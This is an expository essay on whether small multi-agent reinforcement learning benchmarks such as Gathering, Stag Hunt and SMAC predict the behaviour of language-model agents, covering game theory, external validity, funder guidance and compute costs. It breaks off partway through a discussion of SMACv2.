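# Whether multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks predict the behaviour of larger and foundation-model systems

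## Small learning environments, language-model agents and the question between them

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn by trial and error in one shared environment. Researchers use it to study how artificial agents come to cooperate, fight over resources or collude. The environments are mostly small, such as a grid of squares with some apples on it or a table of four payoffs that two players face repeatedly. Most of the agents that companies now sell run instead on large language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before they are used in any game or market. Many of these agents never train in the setting where they end up working. It is therefore unclear how well results from small environments predict the behaviour of the larger systems, and funders have to judge this whenever someone proposes another small benchmark.

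### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each step the agent picks an action based on what it observes of its environment, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. A complete run from a starting state to an end state is an episode. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a standard textbook, describes a training loop in which each agent begins by acting at random and shifts, over many episodes, toward the actions that have brought more reward. An agent that starts with no earlier training is called a tabula rasa agent.

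The usual mathematical description of a setting with several such agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s, and Michael Littman carried it over to reinforcement learning in 1994. It has these parts:

- players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- for every player, a set of available actions;
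- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all players together;
- for every player, a reward function of the state and the joint action;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In many versions a player sees only part of the state. Player i then tries to make its expected discounted reward as large as possible:

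Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ is the state and aₜ is the joint action at step t. The expectation averages over randomness in the environment and in the players' choices.

The game Gathering, from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), shows what the symbols stand for. Two players share a grid where apples grow. Each player sees a window of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead and has eight actions: stepping in four directions, rotating left or right, standing still, and firing a beam. Taking an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple reappears some time later. A player hit twice by the beam is out of the game for a set number of steps. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The discount factor is 0.99,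 so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple within reach.

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in many variants of this game for 40 million steps each. The agents fired their beams more often in variants where apples were slow to grow back and where a hit removed a rival for longer. When beam use changed during training, it almost always increased.

Gathering can serve as a benchmark, which is a fixed environment with a scoring procedure for comparing agents or training methods. The score might be apples collected per episode. The agents' increasing use of the beam is a dynamic, which is a pattern in how behaviour changes through interaction or learning. Either the score or the dynamic could carry over to another system without the other.

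### Several learners at once

Each agent in Gathering had a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, that estimated a quantity Q(o, a): the total discounted reward to expect after seeing observation o and taking action a. Training nudged the estimate after each experience:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's current estimate and its target, which is the reward r it just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available at the next observation o′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward that target.

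With one learner in a fixed environment, the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of results forever, and the estimates have something stable to settle on. A second learner removes that stability. For player one, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a₁ is

Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the other player's actions a₂.

The rules of the game fix the transition function T, but the other player's policy, π₂, changes as that player learns. The environment therefore seems to change from player one's perspective, which is called non-stationarity.

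In Leibo and colleagues' version of Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0 while its partner gets 3. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns 4p on average and defection earns 1 + 2p, so cooperation is better only when p is above one half. Agents will learn opposite behaviour depending on whether their partners happened to cooperate early in training, and each agent's behaviour then changes what its partner learns from.

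The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of a fixed environment, without reasoning about what they are learning. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, note that this can keep agents from finding cooperative policies that would give all of them higher rewards. Leibo and colleagues accepted the approach because they wanted to describe what happens when agents follow a particular learning rule, and because real partners do change. Both positions are reasonable, but the difference matters for forecasting. Agents may fail to cooperate because of the game's incentives or because their learning method ignores what the others are learning, and only the incentives are sure to remain when a different kind of agent plays.

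MARL benchmarks come in a few main families. Repeated matrix games are the smallest, because the whole environment is one payoff table, which makes each a Markov game with a single state. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs Leibo and colleagues use, defection earns one point more than cooperation whatever the partner does, but two defectors get 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each. This makes the game a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act that way.

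Grid-world social dilemmas such as Gathering spread the same conflict over hundreds of small moves, so agents can cooperate to varying degrees. Willis and colleagues used three other environments from the Melting Pot suite, two of which are standard tests for learning methods in social dilemmas. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that regrow more slowly as fewer apples remain and never regrow once bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only while some agent cleans a river, which earns that agent no direct reward.

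Cooperative games such as the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge give all agents a common reward and test whether they can coordinate. Albrecht and colleagues use a simple foraging task in which robots of different skill levels must stand next to an item together to lift it. With three robots and six actions each, a central controller would have to choose among 216 joint actions at every step, whereas three separate agents would each choose among six but have to learn to coordinate their choices.

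Board games such as chess and Go are at the other extreme, since one player's win is the other's loss. Agents often learn these games by self-play, in which they play against current or earlier copies of themselves.

### Agents that begin with human text

A language-model agent acquires its policy through more stages of training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ones. In pretraining, a network with millions to over a trillion parameters reads text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and learns to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of each token uᵢ given the k tokens before it. Pretraining involves no opponent and no reward from a game, though the text contains many examples of people bargaining, sharing,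 cheating and explaining the Prisoner's Dilemma to each other.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given an instruction, it may keep writing as though the instruction were the start of a document, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with a small open model. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on examples of requests with suitable answers. Many developers then add preference tuning. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning makes highly ranked answers more likely.

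So a language model has usually been trained with reinforcement learning before anyone puts it in a game, but with predicted human approval as the reward. A developer may also train it on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code, or on the game itself. Unlike training in Gathering, this further reward training starts with a model that has already been trained. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the technique, it can reinforce only attempts that the model already makes.

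That is true of any agent that learns from its own trials, but agents differ in what they try. The agents in Gathering began by choosing among all eight actions at random and still did so a tenth of the time at the end of training, so they tried every action. Random choice is much less likely to produce a long useful sequence. In Clean Up, an agent may have to clean for many steps in a row before one apple appears, and Willis and colleagues started their agents there from a policy that could already clean and harvest. A language model hardly ever acts at random. It starts with the behaviour that its earlier training made likely, which is its prior. The prior can let the model produce an elaborate plan on its first try, but it can also make a strategy so improbable that the model never discovers it in training.

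Most language-model agents keep the same parameters throughout the setting where they act and learn only from the text they are given, which is called in-context learning. This text includes the history of play and a prompt in which the operator sets out the rules, the goal and perhaps a few examples. Ordinary code around the model assembles the prompts, stores notes, calls tools and turns the model's answers into actions. Van Duijn and colleagues call this code the harness, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word scaffolding.

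The harness also sets the deployment interface: what the agent is shown, what form its output takes and how often the code calls it. An agent in Gathering receives a patch of coloured squares and returns one of eight moves, a thousand times per episode. A language-model agent in the same game might receive a paragraph of description and return a plan for the next fifty steps. Differences in their play could come from the interface as easily as from the training.

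Language models still fit the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as the policy in an ordinary reinforcement-learning loop, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines its setting as a Markov game in Littman's sense, with the same states, actions and rewards. The two kinds of agent can play the same game, but they differ in learning paradigm, which is how an agent acquires its behaviour: from scratch by reward, by pretraining on human data, by reward after pretraining, or from context alone.

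*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used agentic products and sorts them into chat assistants with tools, browser agents and enterprise agents. Foundation models are large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks, and language models are the most familiar kind.

### What funders now ask of a small benchmark

The question became a practical one for applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation problems that involve AI. For its 2025 grant round the foundation published detailed guidance, and according to its *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that guidance covers most of the reasons why it rejects proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* express a particular interest in benchmarks for the cooperative properties of language models and of agents built on them. Benchmarks for MARL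 can still be relevant, the foundation adds, if one of three conditions holds:

- the benchmark is so new and complex that trying it on RL agents first, and on foundation-model agents later, is a sensible order of work;
- the benchmark accurately captures dynamics that the foundation would also expect at a larger scale or with different learning paradigms;
- the benchmark bears directly on an important setting that uses RL agents, and those agents are unlikely to be replaced.

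An applicant needs only one of them. In every case, the foundation also wants a discussion of how the approach applies to state-of-the-art agents and an argument that progress in AI will not soon raise scores to the maximum.

A companion page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Technical and Methodological Guidelines*, explains some of the caution. The foundation says it has turned down many MARL proposals because it doubted that the results would generalise or scale, and it urges applicants in the field to give this special thought. It does not insist on language models, and it accepts that foundational work often needs simplified models. Applicants must justify using tabula rasa agents, and the foundation lists several reasons it might accept: there is little or no human data to learn from, privacy or computing requirements rule out pretraining, an agent without pretraining is expected to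 perform much better, or pretraining makes little difference to the dynamic under study. The last reason is close to the second condition for benchmarks.

The rejections show what reviewers believed about transfer, but they are weak evidence about transfer itself, because a project that never ran has no results to compare with a larger system. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges the uncertainty, telling applicants that it "cannot know for sure" which work will matter for systems that do not exist yet. It also gave $134,175 for a contest at the NeurIPS 2023 conference that used one such benchmark, Melting Pot, to test how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Some of its other preferences have little to do with prediction. For example, it does not expect to fund work on fully cooperative settings or agents that share rewards, which excludes most team games, because it thinks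 the most important failures of cooperation arise between agents with different objectives.

By 2026 funders were considering even larger systems. On June 11 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org in a funding call worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies the call on the grounds that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another, while most safety evaluations test models in isolation.

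Schmidt Sciences' call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, says that stylised games have brought important progress but have important limitations. The funders want testbeds in which populations of frontier-model agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and communication channels. They also want a principled account of the deployment conditions under which a simulation's conclusions can be trusted. Because large populations of frontier models are expensive to run, the call invites work on using distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) as stand-ins. A testbed built from distilled models would contain no tabula rasa agents, but its builders would still have to show that the small system behaves like the large one.

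## What it means for a small environment to predict a larger system

The small environment that researchers study is the proxy, and the larger or different system they want to learn about is the target. How much evidence they need depends on what they want to conclude about the target, and evidence that is ample for a modest conclusion may be nearly worthless for a very ambitious one.

### Four claims of rising strength

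The most modest claim a small environment can support is that a dynamic can occur. The agents in Gathering came to fire beams at each other although hits earned them no reward. One clear case like this is enough to show that learners can start fighting without being instructed or directly rewarded to do so, but it doesn't indicate how often this will happen elsewhere.

A stronger claim is that a change in conditions moves the dynamic in a given direction. Leibo and colleagues saw more beam use where apples grew back slowly, so someone might predict that scarcity will also make trading agents more aggressive, without saying by how much. A benchmark with a leaderboard implies the still stronger claim that methods will keep their ranking in the target system. The most ambitious claim extrapolates a quantity, such as the share of agents that will still cooperate when there are a thousand instead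 of seven.

Economists have debated the same question about laboratory experiments. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, hold that for most such experiments only the direction of an effect has to carry over. When other causes of the outcome take different values outside the laboratory, the size of the effect is sure to carry over only if the cause being studied acts separately from them and the outcome changes linearly with it. For the direction to carry over, it is enough that the outcome always moves the same way as that cause increases and that no change in the other causes reverses this. For instance, students and oil executives will overbid by different amounts in an auction, but public information about the item's value should reduce overbidding in both groups. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, make the same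 distinction for political science and describe generalising the sign of an effect as a practical compromise when the assumptions needed to generalise its size cannot be met.

A ranking of ten methods contains 45 pairwise comparisons, each a directional claim about swapping one method for another, and the full ranking transfers to a larger system only if all 45 hold there. Even small changes to the environment can change a ranking. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared implementations of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop, and found that conclusions about learning algorithms did not generalise from one to another. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) grouped 57 datasets of expert behaviour by source, such as people, planners or trained policies, and found that algorithm rankings agreed less across these groups than across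 random groups of the same size. If rankings fail to transfer between two versions of the same simulated robot, a ranking from a grid world needs a lot of extra evidence before anyone applies it to language models.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests applying safety factors to quantities extrapolated from a simulation, using margins that grow as confidence in the simulation falls. This is sensible, but it amounts to assuming that the extrapolated number is wrong.

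The Cooperative AI Foundation's condition about dynamics requires only the weaker kinds of claim. An applicant could meet it by showing that a drift to defection in the benchmark will also occur at scale, without having any reason to think that the benchmark's best method will be the best elsewhere.

### The same outcome from different causes

Two systems can show the same outcome for unrelated reasons. Theorists have found that Q-learning, the method behind the agents in Gathering, can lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when the agents have no memory. Without memory, an agent cannot punish its partner's last move, so the threat of retaliation cannot sustain this cooperation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023), the agents remember one round, so retaliation can sustain cooperation.

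Someone who only counted cooperative moves might get the same number in both cases. But suppose one player switches to defection. Against a partner without memory the switch pays at once and keeps paying, at least until the partner relearns, whereas a retaliating partner makes it costly from the next round. (Pricing algorithms raise the same issue, since high prices may or may not depend on a threat of punishment.)

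Benchmark scores can hide this sort of difference. Designers of cooperative benchmarks usually let each agent see only part of the state, so it has to infer the rest from what it saw earlier. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, checked whether agents do this in 37 popular scenarios. They trained matched pairs of agents, one with a network that carries information from step to step and one that reacts only to what it currently sees. Agents needed memory for high scores in only 43% of the scenarios. *SMACv2* (2022) found a similar weakness in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which had too little randomness and too little hidden information that mattered. Methods with strong results on the original struggled on a new version that added both.

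Observing an outcome is enough to show that it can occur. Stronger claims, about what happens when conditions or methods change, also require understanding the mechanism, because those changes affect the outcome through it.

### The argument from proxy to target

Someone who expects a dynamic from a small game to appear in a larger system is relying on an argument like this:

1. In the small game, the dynamic arises because of some cause C.
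2. C is present in the target.
3. Nothing in the target cancels C.

Objections to inferring that a dynamic seen in a small environment will appear in a larger system usually come from two ideas in the methodology of experiments, construct validity and external validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. External validity means that a causal relationship found in one experiment also holds in other circumstances. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel explain that a general causal claim needs both, because researchers need construct validity to label the cause correctly and external validity to say under which conditions it works.

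An experimenter may misidentify the cause of a behaviour in the small game. For example, they may report that agents fight because apples are scarce, when the real cause is their learning rule or that the beam they fight with is easy to discover. Hand-crafted features can also be the real cause, and the Cooperative AI Foundation tends not to fund work that depends on them.

Language-model benchmarks have the same problem. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the articles for 445 of them, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks across 53 models and found that benchmarks with similar formats sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. The best way to address this problem is to vary C alone in the small game and see whether the dynamic changes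 with it.

**Is C present in the target?** In most of the small games, C includes each agent adjusting its behaviour to its own reward. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that many systems called multi-agent lack autonomy and social interaction. If one program assigns subtasks to six copies of a model, no copy has its own reward to pursue, so this part of C is absent.

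Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes three levels at which a proxy and a target can differ. The same variables may have different values, as when one group of agents starts out more cooperative. A variable's effect may be stronger, weaker or reversed. The causal structure may also differ, so that a link in the proxy does not exist in the target. For example, a language model with fixed parameters has no link from its rewards to its parameters.

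Checking for such differences leads to a difficulty that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Suppose X causes Y in the proxy through Z. To be sure the same holds in the target, a researcher would want to confirm that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. But a researcher who knew that much about the target would not need the proxy.

Daniel Steel, whose book Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, proposed escaping the circle by comparing only the late stages of the process, where any earlier difference would have to show. Aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but not in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species metabolise them. The early phase was similar in all three. In the later phase, mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better guide to humans.

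For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a comparable check might be to defect once against a language-model agent and see whether it retaliates, which takes far less work than simulating a whole market. Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps much in predicting the effects of an untried intervention, because the late stages have not yet happened in the target system. This matters little for existing language models, since anyone can put one into the small game and watch, but it is a serious problem for a population of millions of agents that nobody has built.

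A result may not carry over to a larger system if something in that system cancels its cause, C. Khosrowi imagines a school where extra teaching helps pupils and another where it lowers their results because classmates look down on anyone who receives it. In a deployed system, C might be an incentive to defect, which an operator's prompt, a spending limit or a human who reviews each deal could cancel. Nobody can rule out every such factor in general. Egami and Hartman therefore insist that external validity is always relative to a target the researcher has named, because no experiment is valid for every target. An applicant who promises relevance to "advanced AI systems" has not named a specific target.

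### A game with one end point

Two small games show how much can depend on an agent's prior. In both, two players without memory play each other repeatedly. Player one cooperates with probability p and player two with probability q, and each adjusts its own probability in the direction that raises its expected payoff.

Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Player one's expected payoff is

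V = 3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q)

The gradient, which is the rate at which this payoff changes as p rises, is

∂V/∂p = −(1 + q)

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the gradient lies between −1 and −2, so it always favours defection, and more strongly when the partner is more cooperative. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) gives a formula for this gradient in any game with two players and two actions, and it yields the same result. The paper's formula for the point where the gradient is zero gives q = −1 here, which is not a probability, so learning continues until both players always defect.

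A cooperative prior can only delay defection. If both players start with the same probability p of cooperating and follow the gradient at unit speed, they reach full defection after ln(1 + p) units of time. This takes about 0.41 units if they start out cooperating 50% of the time and 0.69 units, or 70% longer, if they start at 99%.

The delay can be much longer for a neural network, which adjusts a score that a further function turns into the probability p. A small step in the score changes p by only p(1 − p) times that step. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation. The payoff gradient with respect to the score contains the same factor, so the change in p from each update is proportional to the factor squared. For the same gradient in p, an update at p = 0.99 therefore moves p about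 640 times less than one at p = 0.5. An agent at p = 0.99 also rarely defects, so it rarely receives the higher payoff from defecting.

A language model with a strong cooperative prior could still be cooperating when the training budget runs out. Comparing it with a small network after the same number of updates would then show opposite behaviour, even though both are converging on the same policy.

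### A game with two end points

The Stag Hunt is about trust more than temptation. In the version from Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who tries it alone gets 0, and hunting hare brings 3 whatever the other does. With p and q now the probabilities of hunting stag,

V = 4pq + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p(4q − 3)

∂V/∂p = 4q − 3

The gradient changes sign at q = 3/4. Two tabula rasa agents that start by choosing at random each have a gradient of −1 and end up hunting hare. Two agents whose prior makes them hunt stag 90% of the time each have a gradient of +0.6 and end up hunting stag. The incentives and learning rule are the same in both cases, and both outcomes are stable. If the players start at different probabilities and follow the gradient directly, the line p + q = 1.5 divides the starting pairs that lead to stag from those that lead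 to hare. The set of starting pairs that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction, and the basin for stag contains only an eighth of all possible pairs.

Real learning algorithms also have basins of attraction, whose size depends partly on the learning rule. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested 441 evenly spaced starting points in their own version of Stag Hunt. Ordinary policy-gradient learning, which adjusts each agent's policy in the direction of higher reward, led to cooperation from 27.0% of them. Adding opponent shaping, which accounts for how an agent's actions change what other agents learn, raised the share to 42.6%. The benefit almost disappeared when they repeated the comparison with neural networks in a cooperative cooking game. A typical run scored zero with every method, and a single run out of 25 accounted for nearly all of the best method's average return.

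The boundary also depends on the payoffs. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proved that policy-gradient learning is very unlikely to reach the stag outcome when the penalty for hunting stag alone is large enough. In Leibo and colleagues' Stag Hunt, changing the payoff for hunting stag alone from 0 to −10 would move the boundary from one half to 11/12.

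In a grid world, even the details of movement affect what agents learn. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a version of the game in which the stag runs away. The agents never learned to hunt it because they were unlikely to step on it at the same moment while exploring.

Exploration in the target system can also cancel the effect of a favourable prior, even when that prior is present. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) analyses a game of this type in which the better outcome is stable only if each player chooses it more than two thirds of the time. Enough exploration pushes both players towards choosing at random, whatever they did before. When the exploration fades, they are below that threshold and settle on the worse outcome.

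A result from agents that learn from scratch carries over more safely when learning has only one possible end point, because the prior then affects how long learning takes. If there are several end points, the result shows that one of them can occur, and an agent with a different prior may well reach another. Singh and colleagues proved that gradient learners in games with two players and two actions either settle on a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, or at least earn equilibrium payoffs on average. Their theorem does not determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

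Even here, claims about the direction of an effect can still hold. If the reward for hare is h instead of 3, the gradient becomes 4q − h, so raising h lowers the gradient for both players at every point. That can turn stag hunters into hare hunters but never the reverse, whatever prior they started with. A study of tabula rasa agents could therefore correctly predict that a higher reward for hare reduces stag hunting, even if it wrongly predicts what a given pair of language models will hunt.

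Researchers can find out which kind of game they have by training the agents from many different starting policies and checking whether they converge to the same behaviour. This takes little compute, at least in a small environment. A benchmark proposal that includes this result gives a reviewer much more evidence about transfer than one that reports a hundred runs from random policies.

### Memory and repetition add end points

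The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma may not hold in the repeated game that most researchers care about. The players had no memory, so neither could base its next move on the other's last one. If players have memory and are likely to play again, they can punish defection, which creates new equilibria.

Skyrms shows this with two strategies. One always defects. The other, called trigger, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, and after every round there is a 0.6 chance of another. Two trigger players then expect 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 each, and two defectors expect 2.5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector expects 6.5 and the trigger player 1.5. If p and q now stand for the probabilities of choosing trigger, the gradient is

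∂V/∂p = (7.5 − 6.5)q + (1.5 − 2.5)(1 − q) = 2q − 1

Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt in which players learn to cooperate if they start out choosing the trigger strategy more than half the time. If the chance of another round is 0.99, that threshold falls to 1/197, so even players who rarely choose trigger will learn to cooperate.

Learners usually have more than two strategies. Bertrand and colleagues list three symmetric strategies that are stable for Q-learners in self-play with one round of memory: always defect, trigger, and Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move last time. With the payoffs used here, trigger can be stable but Pavlov can't, because it would need a discount factor above 1. For payoffs that do allow Pavlov, they proved that learners can move from constant defection to cooperation if their initial estimates of future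 reward are high enough, so the outcome depends on the starting point in this case too.

Cooperation remains uncommon among simple learners. In Shcherbinin and colleagues' repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary policy-gradient learners learned to cooperate in 8% of 100 runs, and opponent shaping raised this to 37%. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a related learning method and proves that, over a certain range of discount factors, between 1/16 and 3/4 of starting configurations lead to the trigger equilibrium. The exact share depends partly on how fast the agents learn. Because this range is so wide, small networks and pretrained models could reach different outcomes, and only experiments that train language models in these games can show whether they do.

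## When a new and complex benchmark should start with reinforcement learning

The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that researchers may start a new and complex benchmark with small RL agents, even though they could test language models on it directly. Small agents are much cheaper to run, and researchers know exactly where the agents' behaviour comes from.

### Knowing where behaviour comes from

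A network that starts from random weights has no earlier training to influence its behaviour. Its behaviour comes from the environment, the reward, the learning algorithm, the partners it trained with and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the chance events in a run. A researcher can change one of these and repeat the whole of training. Testing whether some set of documents made a language model more cooperative in the same way would mean repeating pretraining, which is very expensive.

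This control also helps to tell the effects of incentives apart from imitation. If two language models share the apples in a grid world, they may be responding to the rewards or repeating what people do in stories and textbooks. Small networks have no text to imitate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine social dilemmas adapted mainly from Melting Pot, vary the incentives directly. In one of their training methods, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Agent i therefore learns from

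Uᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

With two players, s = 4/5 makes the partner's reward count for a quarter as much as the agent's own. If cooperation rises as s falls across enough seeds, the change in incentives caused it, because everything else stayed the same. The size of the effect may depend on the learning algorithm, so the researcher would have to vary the algorithm too.

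With language models, a benchmark can also be contaminated, meaning that the model's training data included the benchmark's rules, questions or solutions. A good score may then reflect memory. Melting Pot has been public since 2021, so the training data of newer models may well include descriptions of its games, as well as of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Small networks can serve as a control. Suppose a researcher gives a familiar game new names and a new story but keeps the payoffs the same. Small networks that receive only numbers should behave the same in both versions, apart from chance. If a language model cooperates in one version and defects in the other, the change in wording caused the difference.

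Starting with RL may still spoil a benchmark for later tests of language models, because once researchers publish its rules, code and best strategies, the next models can train on them. Withholding some scenarios or generating new ones for each episode helps.

Knowledge of a game can also reach small agents through their designers. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tested several learning methods in a new survival game. In some settings, independent learners beat MAPPO, a popular method that uses information from the whole team during training. The paper concludes that researchers have overfitted such methods to a few familiar environments.

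### What a run costs

Simulators have become much faster since researchers began rewriting them in JAX, a programming library that can run thousands of copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). *JaxMARL* (2023) reports 1,024 training runs of one simple game in 198 seconds, while a single run in an older framework took 70 minutes. A game in which training can end in several ways needs many random seeds to show how often each outcome occurs, and at JaxMARL's speed a researcher can run a thousand in a few minutes.

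More elaborate games usually run more slowly. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator for an online war game. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fighting game between two teams of five, with healers, assassins and other specialists. *R2D-RL* (2026) covers eleven-a-side football and runs on ordinary processors.

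| Environment | Hardware | Steps per second | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* | one H200 GPU | 42.8 million | simulator with random moves |
| Al Omari and colleagues, four agents | one L40S GPU | about 73,000 | simulator and learning |
| Hawili and colleagues | one RTX 5090 GPU | 50,000 | simulator only |
| Hawili and colleagues | one RTX 5090 GPU | about 17,000 | simulator and learning |
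| *R2D-RL* | 32 logical processors | about 400 to 480 | simulator with random moves |

The football simulator would take 24 to 29 days to run a billion steps, not counting the time spent on learning. A billion steps is realistic because each agent in the first Melting Pot experiments trained for that many. According to Guo and colleagues, training in Melting Pot takes either more than 1,000 processors or a long time. Agents train at least 50 times faster in their versions of the games, on a machine with 14 processors and one GPU.

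Language models need far more computation per move. If a model reads 1,000 tokens before each move, a billion moves require a trillion tokens, which is on the scale of a pretraining dataset. A language model doesn't need a billion moves to learn the rules, so the computation needed for evaluation is a fairer comparison. Melting Pot episodes usually last 1,000 steps, and the organisers of its 2023 contest tested most entries in 4,080 episodes each. A language model called at every step would read about four billion tokens for each player it controlled. Asking it for a plan every fifty steps would reduce this to about 80 million, but would also change the deployment interface.

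These costs already limit research. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest for language-model agents. The researchers chose a nine-billion-parameter model to balance performance against the price of calls, and they lacked the compute to report results for any other model.

### Language models can already play

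The strongest argument against waiting is that researchers can now test language models on many of these games as soon as the games exist. Hawili and colleagues included a language-model interface in MARL-BattleGrounds and used it to pit Qwen3.5-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model, against their best RL agents. The model's team made legal moves but didn't coordinate. Qwen3.5-9B is small by the standards of late 2026, so the result is little evidence about the strongest models, but it shows that a paper can include a benchmark's first language-model test alongside its first RL results.

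A pilot like this is affordable. A game of MARL-BattleGrounds lasts at most 300 moves per player, so at 1,000 tokens per move, a team of five would read up to about 1.5 million tokens per game. An applicant who plans to leave language models until a second project should have a better reason than that the models can't play the game.

A project has good reason to start with reinforcement learning if it studies learning itself, for instance how a population drifts from cooperation to conflict during training. Another good reason is that nobody yet knows whether the environment tests what it is meant to test, and finding out may take hundreds of training runs. The history of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) shows why it is worth checking this early.

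### How agents won at StarCraft without looking

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC because researchers in cooperative MARL were mostly using one-off toy problems. In SMAC's small battles, taken from the strategy game StarCraft II, a separate agent controls each unit on one side and the game's scripted AI controls the other side. Agents can see only nearby units and have to win as a team.

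SMAC's 14 battles look varied and difficult. In one, three long-range units must keep retreating while shooting at five pursuers. In another, six fighters must block a corridor against 24. Samvelyan and colleagues hoped SMAC would be a standard for years, and it did become very popular. But Hawili and colleagues recount that by 2021, the best published win rates on most of its popular maps were close to 100%.

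Scores like that could mean that the agents had learned to coordinate on partial information. Benjamin Ellis and colleagues tested this in *SMACv2*. They reasoned that if a battle always starts in the same way, and the same actions always have the same results, there is an optimal plan in which each unit follows a fixed list of actions without using any information about the battlefield.

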